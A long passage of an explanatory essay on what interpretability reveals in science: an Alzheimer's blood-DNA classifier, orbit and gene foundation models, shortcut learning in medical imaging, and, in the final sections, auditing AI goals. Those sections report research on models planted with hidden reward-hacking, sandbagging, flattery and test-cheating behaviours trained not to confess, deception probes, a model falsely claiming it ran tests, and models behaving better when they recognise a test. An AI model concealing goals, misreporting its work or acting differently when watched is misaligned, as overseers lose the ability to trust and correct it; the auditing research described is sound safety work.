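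Attribution therefore seems most useful when the data are too large for people to search by eye. The DNA fragments in blood are one example, because a single sample holds millions of them.

### What an Alzheimer's detector relied on

When cells die, they release DNA into the blood. Inside the cell, this DNA is wound around clusters of protein, forming units called nucleosomes. Enzymes tend to cut between nucleosomes, so many fragments are about 167 letters long, with 147 letters wound around the protein and a short link. Cells also attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to their DNA. The pattern of tags varies between cell types, and earlier research had linked changes in it to Alzheimer's disease.

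The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing either a DNA letter or a methyl group. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from blood. The classifier combines the activations for all the DNA fragments from one region of the genome, then combines the regions into a prediction for the person. Its training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

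In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported the two companies' study of this system. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the last layer of Pleiades, but were less successful at reading a fragment's location in the genome. Probes cannot show which information the classifier uses, so the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to score its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to dominate.

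They also report that the activations follow a U-shaped curve as fragments get longer, and that the curve behaves unusually at lengths with a known biological meaning. This is harder to assess because they describe the curvature as lowest around 167 letters in one passage and as peaking there in another.

### Eleven measures in place of the network

To turn this reading into a hypothesis, Goodfire and Prima Mente tried to *distil* the finding, or build a much simpler model that captures what the large one uses. They chose seven measures of fragment length, including the average and the share of fragments shorter than the 147-letter core. They calculated each measure in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates.

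With so many candidates and only 81 people, some would separate patients from healthy people by luck. The researchers therefore drew 100 random resamples of the training group and kept only the measures that their procedure selected in at least 90 of them. Eleven survived. A logistic regression then combines these into a probability of disease:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{11}x_{11})}}$$

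Each $x_j$ is one of the measures, and each $b_j$ is a weight that gives the strength and direction of that measure's effect on the result. The share of fragments shorter than the core appeared unusually often among the eleven. The hypothesis is therefore that Alzheimer's changes fragment lengths in certain regions of the genome, and that very short fragments are especially informative. Anyone with sequenced blood samples can test this without access to Pleiades.

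The published scores for the simple model measure how well it predicts the diagnosis, not how often it agrees with Pleiades about the same person. Craven and Shavlik reported both kinds of figure for their heart-disease tree. The rate of agreement with Pleiades matters little for learning about Alzheimer's, but anyone using the simple model to explain Pleiades would need it.

### What 25 people can show

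The researchers tested the simple model on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA. They differed from the training group in age, in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and possibly in how their blood was collected and sequenced. For comparison, the researchers ran the same selection procedure on methylation and on estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

They report AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for earthquake aftershocks. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person.

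| Measures used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because each person has a large effect on the score. Suppose 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's. There would then be 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the model ranked about 122 of them correctly. Each patient would appear in 13 pairs, so moving one patient from the highest score to the lowest would reduce the AUROC by 0.08.

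The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, which is some evidence that length carries information about the disease, but it runs from little better than guessing to excellent. The evidence that length is better than methylation is weaker, since methylation's interval reaches 0.79. The data also cannot show that adding methylation or cell type to length helps, because a rise from 0.78 to 0.84 is small compared with the uncertainty.

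A larger study could resolve much of this uncertainty, because the width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. If the score stayed at 0.78 in a group of 250, the interval would be about 0.72 to 0.84.

### Disease or the handling of blood

Goodfire warns that fragment length might predict the diagnosis because it reflects either the disease or how the researchers collected the data. The second possibility is serious because fragment lengths also depend on what happens to blood after it is drawn.

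Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026) found that blood cells release extra DNA, in fragments of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 letters, when laboratories are slow to process a sample (*Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels*). *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, which included 219 clinical samples, found shorter fragments in plasma processed immediately than in archived samples. It also found differences in fragment size between seven commercial DNA extraction kits.

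A delay could therefore create a false sign of disease. Suppose 20 of every 100 fragments in a fresh sample are short, and 25 long fragments leak from blood cells while the sample waits. The share of short fragments falls from 20% to 16%. If the healthy volunteers' samples usually waited longer than the patients', the patients would seem to have a larger share of short fragments even if the disease had no effect.

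To guard against this, the researchers ranked the regions within each person on each measure and used the ranks in place of the raw values. If handling changes every region in the same way, the ranks stay the same. But DNA from blood cells might affect some regions more than others, and ranking would not remove that difference.

Berman and colleagues also offer some reassurance, because they concluded that the short fragments in their cancer samples were not artefacts. Those fragments came from blood cells as well as tumours, which suggested inflammation or another response of the whole body. A real signal in Alzheimer's patients might likewise reflect general illness. But the Alzheimer's model scored only 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62) on a group with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect neurodegeneration in general. That result does not rule out an artefact, because a difference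 in how the Alzheimer's studies handled patients' and volunteers' blood would not carry over to the Parkinson's group either.

Before such a signal could guide treatment, doctors would also need to know how it performs when most people tested are healthy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, say that an AUC alone cannot show this. For example, if one in ten people tested has the disease, and the test detects 80% of patients and correctly clears 80% of healthy people, fewer than a third of its positive results will be correct.

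### A customer's result, still awaiting a larger test

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells interpretability services, and its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* presents Prima Mente as a customer. Goodfire's sales page, *Life Sciences*, calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That claim is too strong for a hypothesis with a lower limit of 0.56 on 25 people. The research post more cautiously describes the work as an early proof of concept.

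The companies say experiments and tests in larger groups are under way and that a publication will follow. As of early December 2026, neither a larger validation nor an independent critique appears to have been published. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the work from scratch, because *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) describes the model's training data as proprietary.

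Prima Mente is also running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK, according to the trade publication GEN. Good results would support the full model, but would not show that it works because of fragment length or that the disease causes the change in length. A new test would also face competition, since US regulators had cleared four blood tests for diagnosing Alzheimer's by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026). The finding could matter to biologists even if it never leads to a better test.

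### What looking inside added

Researchers who thought of fragment length could have tested it without Pleiades. Cancer researchers already used it, and *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) had reported measurements from 48 people with stroke and 20 healthy people. The companies' comparison of length, methylation and cell type needed only the sequenced blood and a standard statistical procedure.

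Pleiades gave them a reason to put it there. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", meaning that interpretability helps scientists decide which of many possible signals to test first. The claim is reasonable, and triage could save a great deal of laboratory time, but nobody has measured how much. This could be measured if one team worked from the attributions, another worked from the data alone, and a third party counted the false leads each followed before finding a signal that held up in new patients.

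Medical researchers could make their next test more demanding by following the example of the knot project. The mathematicians found the flaw in their first conjecture by constructing difficult cases, after millions of ordinary knots had failed to reveal it. Medical researchers can similarly divide one person's blood into several tubes, process them after different delays, and check whether the model's score changes. They can also recruit people with other forms of dementia, or use hospitals with different procedures. Even if the signal holds up in all these tests, it will remain a statistical association until experiments show how the disease alters the fragments.

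If the signal disappears, Goodfire's account of Pleiades could still be right, because the classifier may have relied on an artefact in the original 81 samples. Testing that account requires intervening on the model, such as by deleting the nine features and checking whether its diagnoses change. The customer story mentions removing the main signals to study weaker ones, but gives no results.

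## Accurate models that have not learned the mechanism

Training rewards a network for correct predictions, whether it reaches them through the mechanism behind the data or through some other pattern. If the network relies on another pattern, even a perfectly accurate interpretation of its internals will not reveal the mechanism.

Astronomers could predict the planets before they could explain them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which gave very precise predictions but no reason for the shape. Isaac Newton later supplied the reason. The sun pulls on each planet with a force

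$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law, and so do answers to many questions that his geometry could not address.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits would arrive at Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

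They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how the network generalises instead of reading its activations as an ordinary probe does. They fine-tuned the network on a small data set in which the answer depends only on the quantities in Newton's theory (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), then looked at its answers for cases it was not shown. If the network had organised its knowledge around those quantities, it should give similar answers for orbits where they are similar. Across 100 such data sets, it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

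Vafa and colleagues also asked the network for the force itself. Even after they gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They next fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies:

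| Galaxy | Formula that best fitted the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\dfrac{r\,[\,1.45+\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))\,]}{1+m_2 r}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time when it was run on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities directly.

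That comparison is a little unfair, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network may have been unable to infer it. But a network that had learned the law and lacked only the mass should still have predicted a weaker force at greater distances. The five formulas also don't show that the network uses those laws, because a search for a simple formula always returns something, and the result will be arbitrary if the predictions follow no simple formula.

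An experiment with the board game Othello in the same study offers a clue to how this happens. The researchers trained several kinds of network on the game's moves, and the move each network ranked first was legal about 90% of the time or more. When they fine-tuned one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same predictions, so training did little to make the network distinguish between them.

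### One network like Kepler and one like Newton

Design choices partly caused the failure on orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any other two. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had only partly recovered the spatial layout of the bins. The best linear prediction of a bin's coordinate from its internal representation had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that cannot locate two bodies accurately will struggle to work out the distance between them.

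Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, adding some noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. In Newton's theory, two are enough if they are close together in time:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^3}$$

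Here $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms move the planet in a straight line at its current speed, and the last bends its path towards the sun. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

The researchers used linear probes to look for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse. The best $R^2$ in each case was:

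| Past positions visible | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the short view represented the force almost perfectly, while the one with the long view represented the ellipse. The long view also gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the network by accuracy alone would have picked the one that represented less of Newtonian mechanics.

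This result is encouraging for finding laws in networks, but it depended on already knowing the law. The researchers chose two positions because Newton's law needs two, and they probed for force because they knew it mattered. Every simulated sun also had the same mass. If the masses had varied, two positions would not have been enough, since they show where a planet is going but not how hard its sun is pulling. The probe evidence also does not prove that the network uses the force it represents.

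### Genes that rise and fall together

In cell biology, nobody knows the complete mechanism to check a network against. Geneformer was trained on roughly 30 million human cells and scGPT on roughly 33 million. The data list which genes are active in each cell and how strongly, and the models learn to predict some of this information from the rest.

Genes that tend to be active in the same cells are *co-expressed*. *Regulation* is a causal relationship in which one gene controls another, often by producing a transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off. For example, MKI67 and TOP2A are both active in dividing cells, so a model can predict the activity of one from the other. But a biologist could not infer from this correlation alone what would happen to TOP2A if she silenced MKI67.

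Suppose a gene C is active in half of all cells and switches on both A and B, which are otherwise off. Then

$$P(B \text{ on} \mid A \text{ off}) = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(B \text{ on} \mid do(A \text{ off})) = 0.5$$

where $do$ means that someone has silenced A. In undisturbed cells, B is always off when A is off. Silencing A does nothing to B, which stays on in half the cells. A model can learn the first number perfectly from undisturbed cells and have no idea of the second.

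Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Overall, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's matched an entry in a database of known biology, such as a pathway or a set of interacting proteins. The share ranged from 29% to 59% depending on the model and layer. In tests of 50 Geneformer features, deleting a feature disrupted predictions for the genes it was named after more than predictions for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. This is evidence that Geneformer uses what the features represent.

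To test whether Geneformer's features reflect gene regulation, Kendiukhov used cells in which experimenters had silenced one gene at a time. The features changed for 92 of 100 silenced genes. But only three (6.2%) of the 48 silenced genes that code for transcription factors affected features linked to the genes they are known to control. New SAEs trained on a wider range of tissues raised the number to five, but none of the original three was among them, so the increase looks more like noise than a clearer signal.

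The test was demanding because silencing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which left little to match, and the database of known targets covers only a fraction of the real ones. In a broader related study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov deleted features in early layers, recorded which later features changed, and turned these links into predictions about pairs of genes. The predicted direction of change matched the real one after silencing in 56.4% of 282,250 pairs.

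Kendiukhov compares this with a chance level of 50%, which is right only if rises and falls are about equally common in the predictions or in the real changes. In the main Geneformer run, 80% of the links were negative. If 80% of the gene predictions and 60% of the real changes were falls (the 60% is invented for illustration), predictions and real changes paired at random would agree $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$ of the time. The models may therefore contain even less information about direction than the result suggests.

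The other results were no better. The predicted and real sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.038, where 0 means no relationship. The predicted targets were unusually likely to respond for 36 of 599 silenced genes (6.0%), when about 5% would pass the same test by chance. Predictions supported by both Geneformer and scGPT got the direction right 57.3% of the time, barely more often than other predictions. Agreement between two models adds little evidence if both have learned the same co-expression.

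### Shortcuts in hospitals and laboratories

The orbit network and Geneformer learned patterns that belong to planets and cells, but a network can also learn a *shortcut* that comes from how people collected the data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. Explanation methods showed that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and the systems failed when tested in new hospitals.

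DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers gathered the images, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. If most of the images of infected patients come from one group of hospitals and most of the others from somewhere else, anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the diagnosis. They warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. Images from the new hospital may contain the same misleading pattern.

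Researchers can also look for shortcuts by changing the image. *RoentMod* (2026) digitally added one disease to chest X-rays that showed none and found that existing models also gave higher probabilities for other diseases. A doctor might also raise those probabilities if the diseases often occur together, so deciding whether each increase reflects a shortcut requires medical judgement.

Models trained on DNA data can also learn shortcuts. To map nucleosomes, biologists treat DNA with an enzyme called MNase, which digests the exposed stretches between them, and sequence the fragments that survive. But MNase cuts more readily at some sequences than others, especially those rich in A and T. A network trained to predict the fragments from the DNA sequence therefore learns where the enzyme tends to cut as well as where the nucleosomes are.

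*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026), from the Stowers Institute, introduces a method called PISA that makes this visible. Ordinary attribution gives each DNA letter one score for its effect on a whole region. PISA calculates a separate Shapley value, $P_{i \to j}$, for the effect of the letter at position $i$ on the prediction at position $j$. It can therefore reveal a sequence that raises the prediction in one place and lowers it in another, even when these effects may cancel out in a single score. It also separates local from distant effects. Enzyme preferences are local, so they form a bright band along the diagonal of a grid of all the values. The band appeared for MNase in yeast and for another enzyme, Tn5, in fruit flies.

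The researchers then removed the MNase band with a neat piece of reasoning. A nucleosome has two ends, about 150 letters apart. A letter that helps position the nucleosome should affect both ends equally, while a letter that merely attracts the enzyme affects only the end next to it. For a letter $i$ near the left end $a$ of a nucleosome whose right end is $b$,

$$\text{bias}_{i \to a} \approx P_{i \to a} - P_{i \to b}$$

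They used these differences to train one model on the bias alone, froze it, and trained a second model to account for what was left. The corrected model gave a much clearer list of the sequences that position nucleosomes. Some of these sequences influence a stretch four or five nucleosomes long.

The list also passed a test in living cells. The researchers used the model to choose up to three mutations that would move a nucleosome off a particular site in the yeast genome, and then made those mutations. The nucleosome moved as predicted in two of the three designs they tested.

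### Do mechanisms have to be built in?

Posner and colleagues generalise from cases like these, arguing that interpretability treats training and explanation as separate steps. In their view, because training does not constrain how a network organises its knowledge, the network may predict well without containing any mechanism for later analysis to extract. They propose encouraging networks to learn mechanisms during training.

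They define a mechanism as a set of variables together with a rule for how those variables change, and they propose models with a small library of such mechanisms for use in many settings. In outline, training would minimise

$$\Omega_p + \Omega_c + \sum_{e} L_{\text{pred}}(e)$$

The last term is the prediction error, summed over every environment $e$. $\Omega_p$ penalises a complicated library, and $\Omega_c$ encourages the model to explain new environments by recombining mechanisms it already has. Such a model should need only one law of gravity for all five galaxies, with different masses filled in. Nobody has yet built a complete model of this kind, and Posner and colleagues accept that larger predictive models might develop some of these properties without special design.

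Liu and colleagues' experiment supports part of the argument, since a restriction imposed during training produced a much better representation of force. But they knew which restriction to impose because Newton had already found the law, and a biologist studying gene regulation has no known law to work from. General preferences for simplicity and reuse may help, but Posner and colleagues note that methods that search directly for simple equations have mostly rediscovered known laws in isolated physical systems.

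The claim that explanation "cannot simply be extracted after training" is harder to reconcile with the successes. Nobody trained the knot network or AlphaZero to organise its knowledge into mechanisms, yet the knot network led mathematicians to a theorem and grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero. A network can help people find an explanation that it does not contain. Posner and colleagues themselves say that protein models have features for real biological concepts.

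The yeast experiment is a more direct challenge, because a model trained only to predict was mostly correct about the effects of interventions. A likely reason is that its input was DNA sequence. Sequence influences where nucleosomes sit, but nucleosomes do not change the sequence, so the direction of causation was clear. Geneformer's inputs and outputs are both gene activity, where the influence could run either way or come from a third gene. Whether a predictive model is worth searching for causes may therefore depend as much on its data as on its design. Even so, McAnany and colleagues say that PISA reveals the sequence rules a model has learned, but not the proteins and processes that produce those rules in a cell.

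A regularity without a mechanism can also be new knowledge. Kepler's ellipses were a great discovery decades before anyone could explain them, and a blood test based on fragment length could help patients even if nobody knew why it worked. Similarly, if an unstudied gene is always active alongside genes for DNA repair, a biologist has a good reason to check whether it is involved in repair. But she cannot choose it as a drug target on that basis, because a drug is an intervention and co-expression alone doesn't show what an intervention would do. She also needs evidence that the pattern holds beyond the training data, which is the problem of link uncertainty again.

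### A failed discovery that is a successful audit

Finding that a model relies on a shortcut is useful to an auditor, even if it disappoints a scientist. DeGrave and colleagues' work teaches a doctor nothing about COVID-19, but it gives a hospital an excellent reason not to buy the systems. The hospital needs only a faithful account of what the systems rely on, which is most valuable when the model-world link is missing.

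Vafa and colleagues' network predicted positions almost perfectly but had not learned the law of gravity. This result adds no new physics, but it shows engineers that such a network should not be trusted to calculate forces. Measuring the accuracy of its position predictions would never have revealed this.

Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on the research question. The diagonal band in the PISA grids reflects how MNase actually cuts DNA, so it would be useful to someone studying the enzyme and was an obstacle only to people studying nucleosomes.

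One shortcut is enough to invalidate a scientific claim, but an auditor who finds one should keep looking for others. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed that a network can easily make surprisingly accurate predictions that make no medical sense. Their models appeared to tell from a knee X-ray whether a person drank beer. According to Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, such models pick up differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, and one could even learn the year of an X-ray. Attempts to remove these cues were only marginally successful, because the models learned other hidden patterns instead.

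## Reading a model's goals

A hospital deciding whether to buy a COVID-19 detector needs to know what the system relies on, but a company about to give a chat assistant access to its computers also needs to know what goals the assistant has. A *goal* here is whatever inside a network makes its choices favour the same outcome across many situations.

A model's goals are harder to identify than its concepts. A binding site occupies particular positions in a protein, so a biologist can compare the positions where a feature fires with those listed in a database. An assistant that quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy would have features for Russia, but so would any other assistant that learned from the news. The difference would be in how those features affect its advice, and it would show only when a user asks for advice.

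A model's goal may not be stored in one place. A network could store a description of a target outcome and compare its options against it. Or it could have hundreds of separate learned responses, such as one for trade disputes and another for elections, that all promote the same outcome. The two networks might behave identically, but only the first has a single component that an auditor could find and delete.

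Different goals can also lead to the same choices. An assistant that aims to help its users and one that aims for high ratings will both answer correctly whenever users can recognise a correct answer. Their answers differ only where a wrong answer would please the user more. Examining an assistant's internal representations does not automatically reveal which goal it has, because both assistants need to represent what the user wants.

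### Four teams and one planted goal

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a goal in a model and asking colleagues to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a *reward-hacking* objective, which means aiming for whatever scores well in training instead of what the developers want. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three of them found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment.

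The experiment took place at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But the experiment also produced methods that need no access to activations. Chat models learn from conversations in which the user's and assistant's turns are marked, and Marks's group asked the model to write the *user's* next message. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as someone else. The group also had the model continue plain text that wasn't part of a conversation.

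Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can find a planted goal. This is much weaker evidence of how much the interpretability tools contributed, because four is a small number, teams differ in skill, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Members of Marks's group later had AI agents audit the model, which makes the game repeatable but still tests only one hidden goal. Methods that use only a model's outputs also have limits, since auditors restricted to them in another game could not identify models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

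### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight chat model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One flatters every user. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Others invent citations about AI safety, or write code that passes the tests for an impossible problem without solving it.

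Each behaviour has four versions. The researchers taught it either with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or with 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

The auditor was an agent built on a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most runs, use one additional tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

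| Additional tool | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answer, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

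None of the three best tools reads activations. Much of their success came from the helper model, which produced many varied prompts and returned all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it.

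The five tools that work on activations helped only with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations, and they reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points after the stronger training.

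One of the best results for an SAE involved a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools with a helper model each succeeded in 15.

No tool that reads activations helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The SAE tool recorded activations on 50 generic questions, and favouritism that depends on who is asking may never have been active then. Asking the model to write the user's turn worked much better, because it wrote messages from users who said they were from Anthropic. Using these messages, the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

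Relevant evidence was not always enough. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and did not check whether the model was hardcoding the expected test answers. A biologist can test a feature by seeing where else it fires, without first guessing its significance, but the agent had to think of cheating when the feature only represented programming problems.

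A stronger investigator might make that connection more often, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools. The results are therefore better evidence of what Haiku 4.5 could do with an SAE than of what can be learned from one.

The scores are also generous because a real auditor with ten guesses, one of them right, would still have to work out which one. Every model in the set has a hidden behaviour, so the scores do not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a harmless model.

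### Looking for deception directly

Instead of searching for each possible goal, an auditor could look for deception itself, since a model with a hidden goal will probably have to deceive someone. A simple way to do this is to collect honest and dishonest responses, record the activations for each, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{honest}} - \bar h_{\text{dishonest}}$$

She can then use $v$ as a probe, by calculating how far a new activation lies along it, or as an intervention, by adding it to the activations to make the model more honest.

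The honesty tool in *AuditBench* intervened on the model by adding a vector, made from honest and dishonest examples, at every token in one layer. It was the least successful tool in the table because the altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they had not engaged in, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The vector may have represented the style of a confession as much as honesty. The result shows that such a vector can have effects its name does not suggest, but not that a probe based on the same vector would fail, since a probe only reads the vector's direction and does not push the model along it.

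Choosing training examples is a general problem for deception probes. The easiest way to get labelled lies is to instruct a model to lie, but a model that lies on instruction is not deceiving the person who instructed it. A probe trained on such lies could learn to detect the instruction, or talk about lying, and miss a model that deceives its developers without being told to. Probes did detect the trigger in the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, but the researchers had planted that behaviour and knew what to test for.

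Even a very accurate probe would produce many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and that 100 of a million answers are deceptive. It would flag 95 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct. The probe could still be useful to a company able to review about 10,000 answers, because the company would otherwise have to review a million. But a single flag would not be enough to conclude that a model had deceived anyone.

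### Internal evidence before a release

Developers already use internal evidence when deciding whether to release a model. They report it in system cards, the long documents on testing and safety that accompany new models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company looked for places where the model's activations contained something its writing left out.

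It used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that takes the activation at one token and describes it in ordinary English. An AI investigator used the tool on transcripts that automated monitoring had flagged as concerning, and people reviewed the patterns it found. The activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version.

In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in test runs. It could not run code in that session, so a reader could tell that the report was false without looking inside the model. The tool's descriptions at the words "wins decisively" included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests that the false report was not an honest mistake.

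In another transcript, the model behaved well. A lonely user became dependent on it over many simulated months, and it declined to make major decisions for them and kept encouraging them to see friends and a therapist. Nobody mentioned a test, yet the tool's descriptions of the conversation included "reward-model scoring example". If that description is accurate, the transcript is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real user, because the model may have been behaving well for a grader.

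Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns pointed to significant misalignment. However, the tool is a language model, so its descriptions can be plausible but wrong. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, a similar tool "may confabulate", so Anthropic gave weight to ideas that recurred across many tokens. A recurring idea is less likely to be a random error, but it could still be a systematic one. Anthropic reports no intervention in these two cases, so they are evidence of what the model represented but not of why it acted.

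The earlier card, from April 2026, did include interventions. Anthropic recorded activations while Claude Mythos Preview processed stories about characters with various emotions, and built concept vectors from those activations. Pushing the model's activations towards positive emotions made it take destructive actions more often, and pushing them towards negative emotions made it take them less often. An auditor who relied on the vectors' names might have predicted the opposite effect.

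### What happens when a model does not recognise the test

Many of these findings concern *evaluation awareness*, meaning that a model distinguishes a test from real use. An auditor can measure its effect by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and rerunning the test. If the model then behaves worse, some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

Anthropic suppressed the representation in Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, during behavioural audits, tests of deception and flattery, and a test of biology knowledge. This led to what the company called "modest increases in certain forms" of misbehaviour (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Unlike a probe, the intervention shows that the representation affects what the model does. It also shows that the earlier test results were slightly too favourable. Changing activations can also make a model behave worse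 simply by disrupting it, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

The effect would be less worrying if models rarely recognised tests. For Mythos Preview, internal evidence suggested that the model considered the possibility in about 29% of the transcripts in Anthropic's main behavioural audit. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the April card, breaks this down by turn:

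| Evidence that the model recognised a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Activations only | 6.5% |
| Written text only | 0.8% |
| Activations and written text | 0.3% |

The activations clearly indicated awareness of being tested in 6.8% of turns, but the model also mentioned it in its text in only 0.3%, or about 4% of those cases. An auditor who read only the text would therefore have missed nearly all of them. But the internal method apparently missed many cases too. The model wrote about being tested in 1.1% of turns, and the activations clearly matched in only 0.3%, so the method missed almost three-quarters of the cases that can be checked against the model's own words. The two measures may have been taken at different points in each turn, which would make this comparison too harsh. Still, the gap is a reason to treat the 29% as a rough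 estimate.

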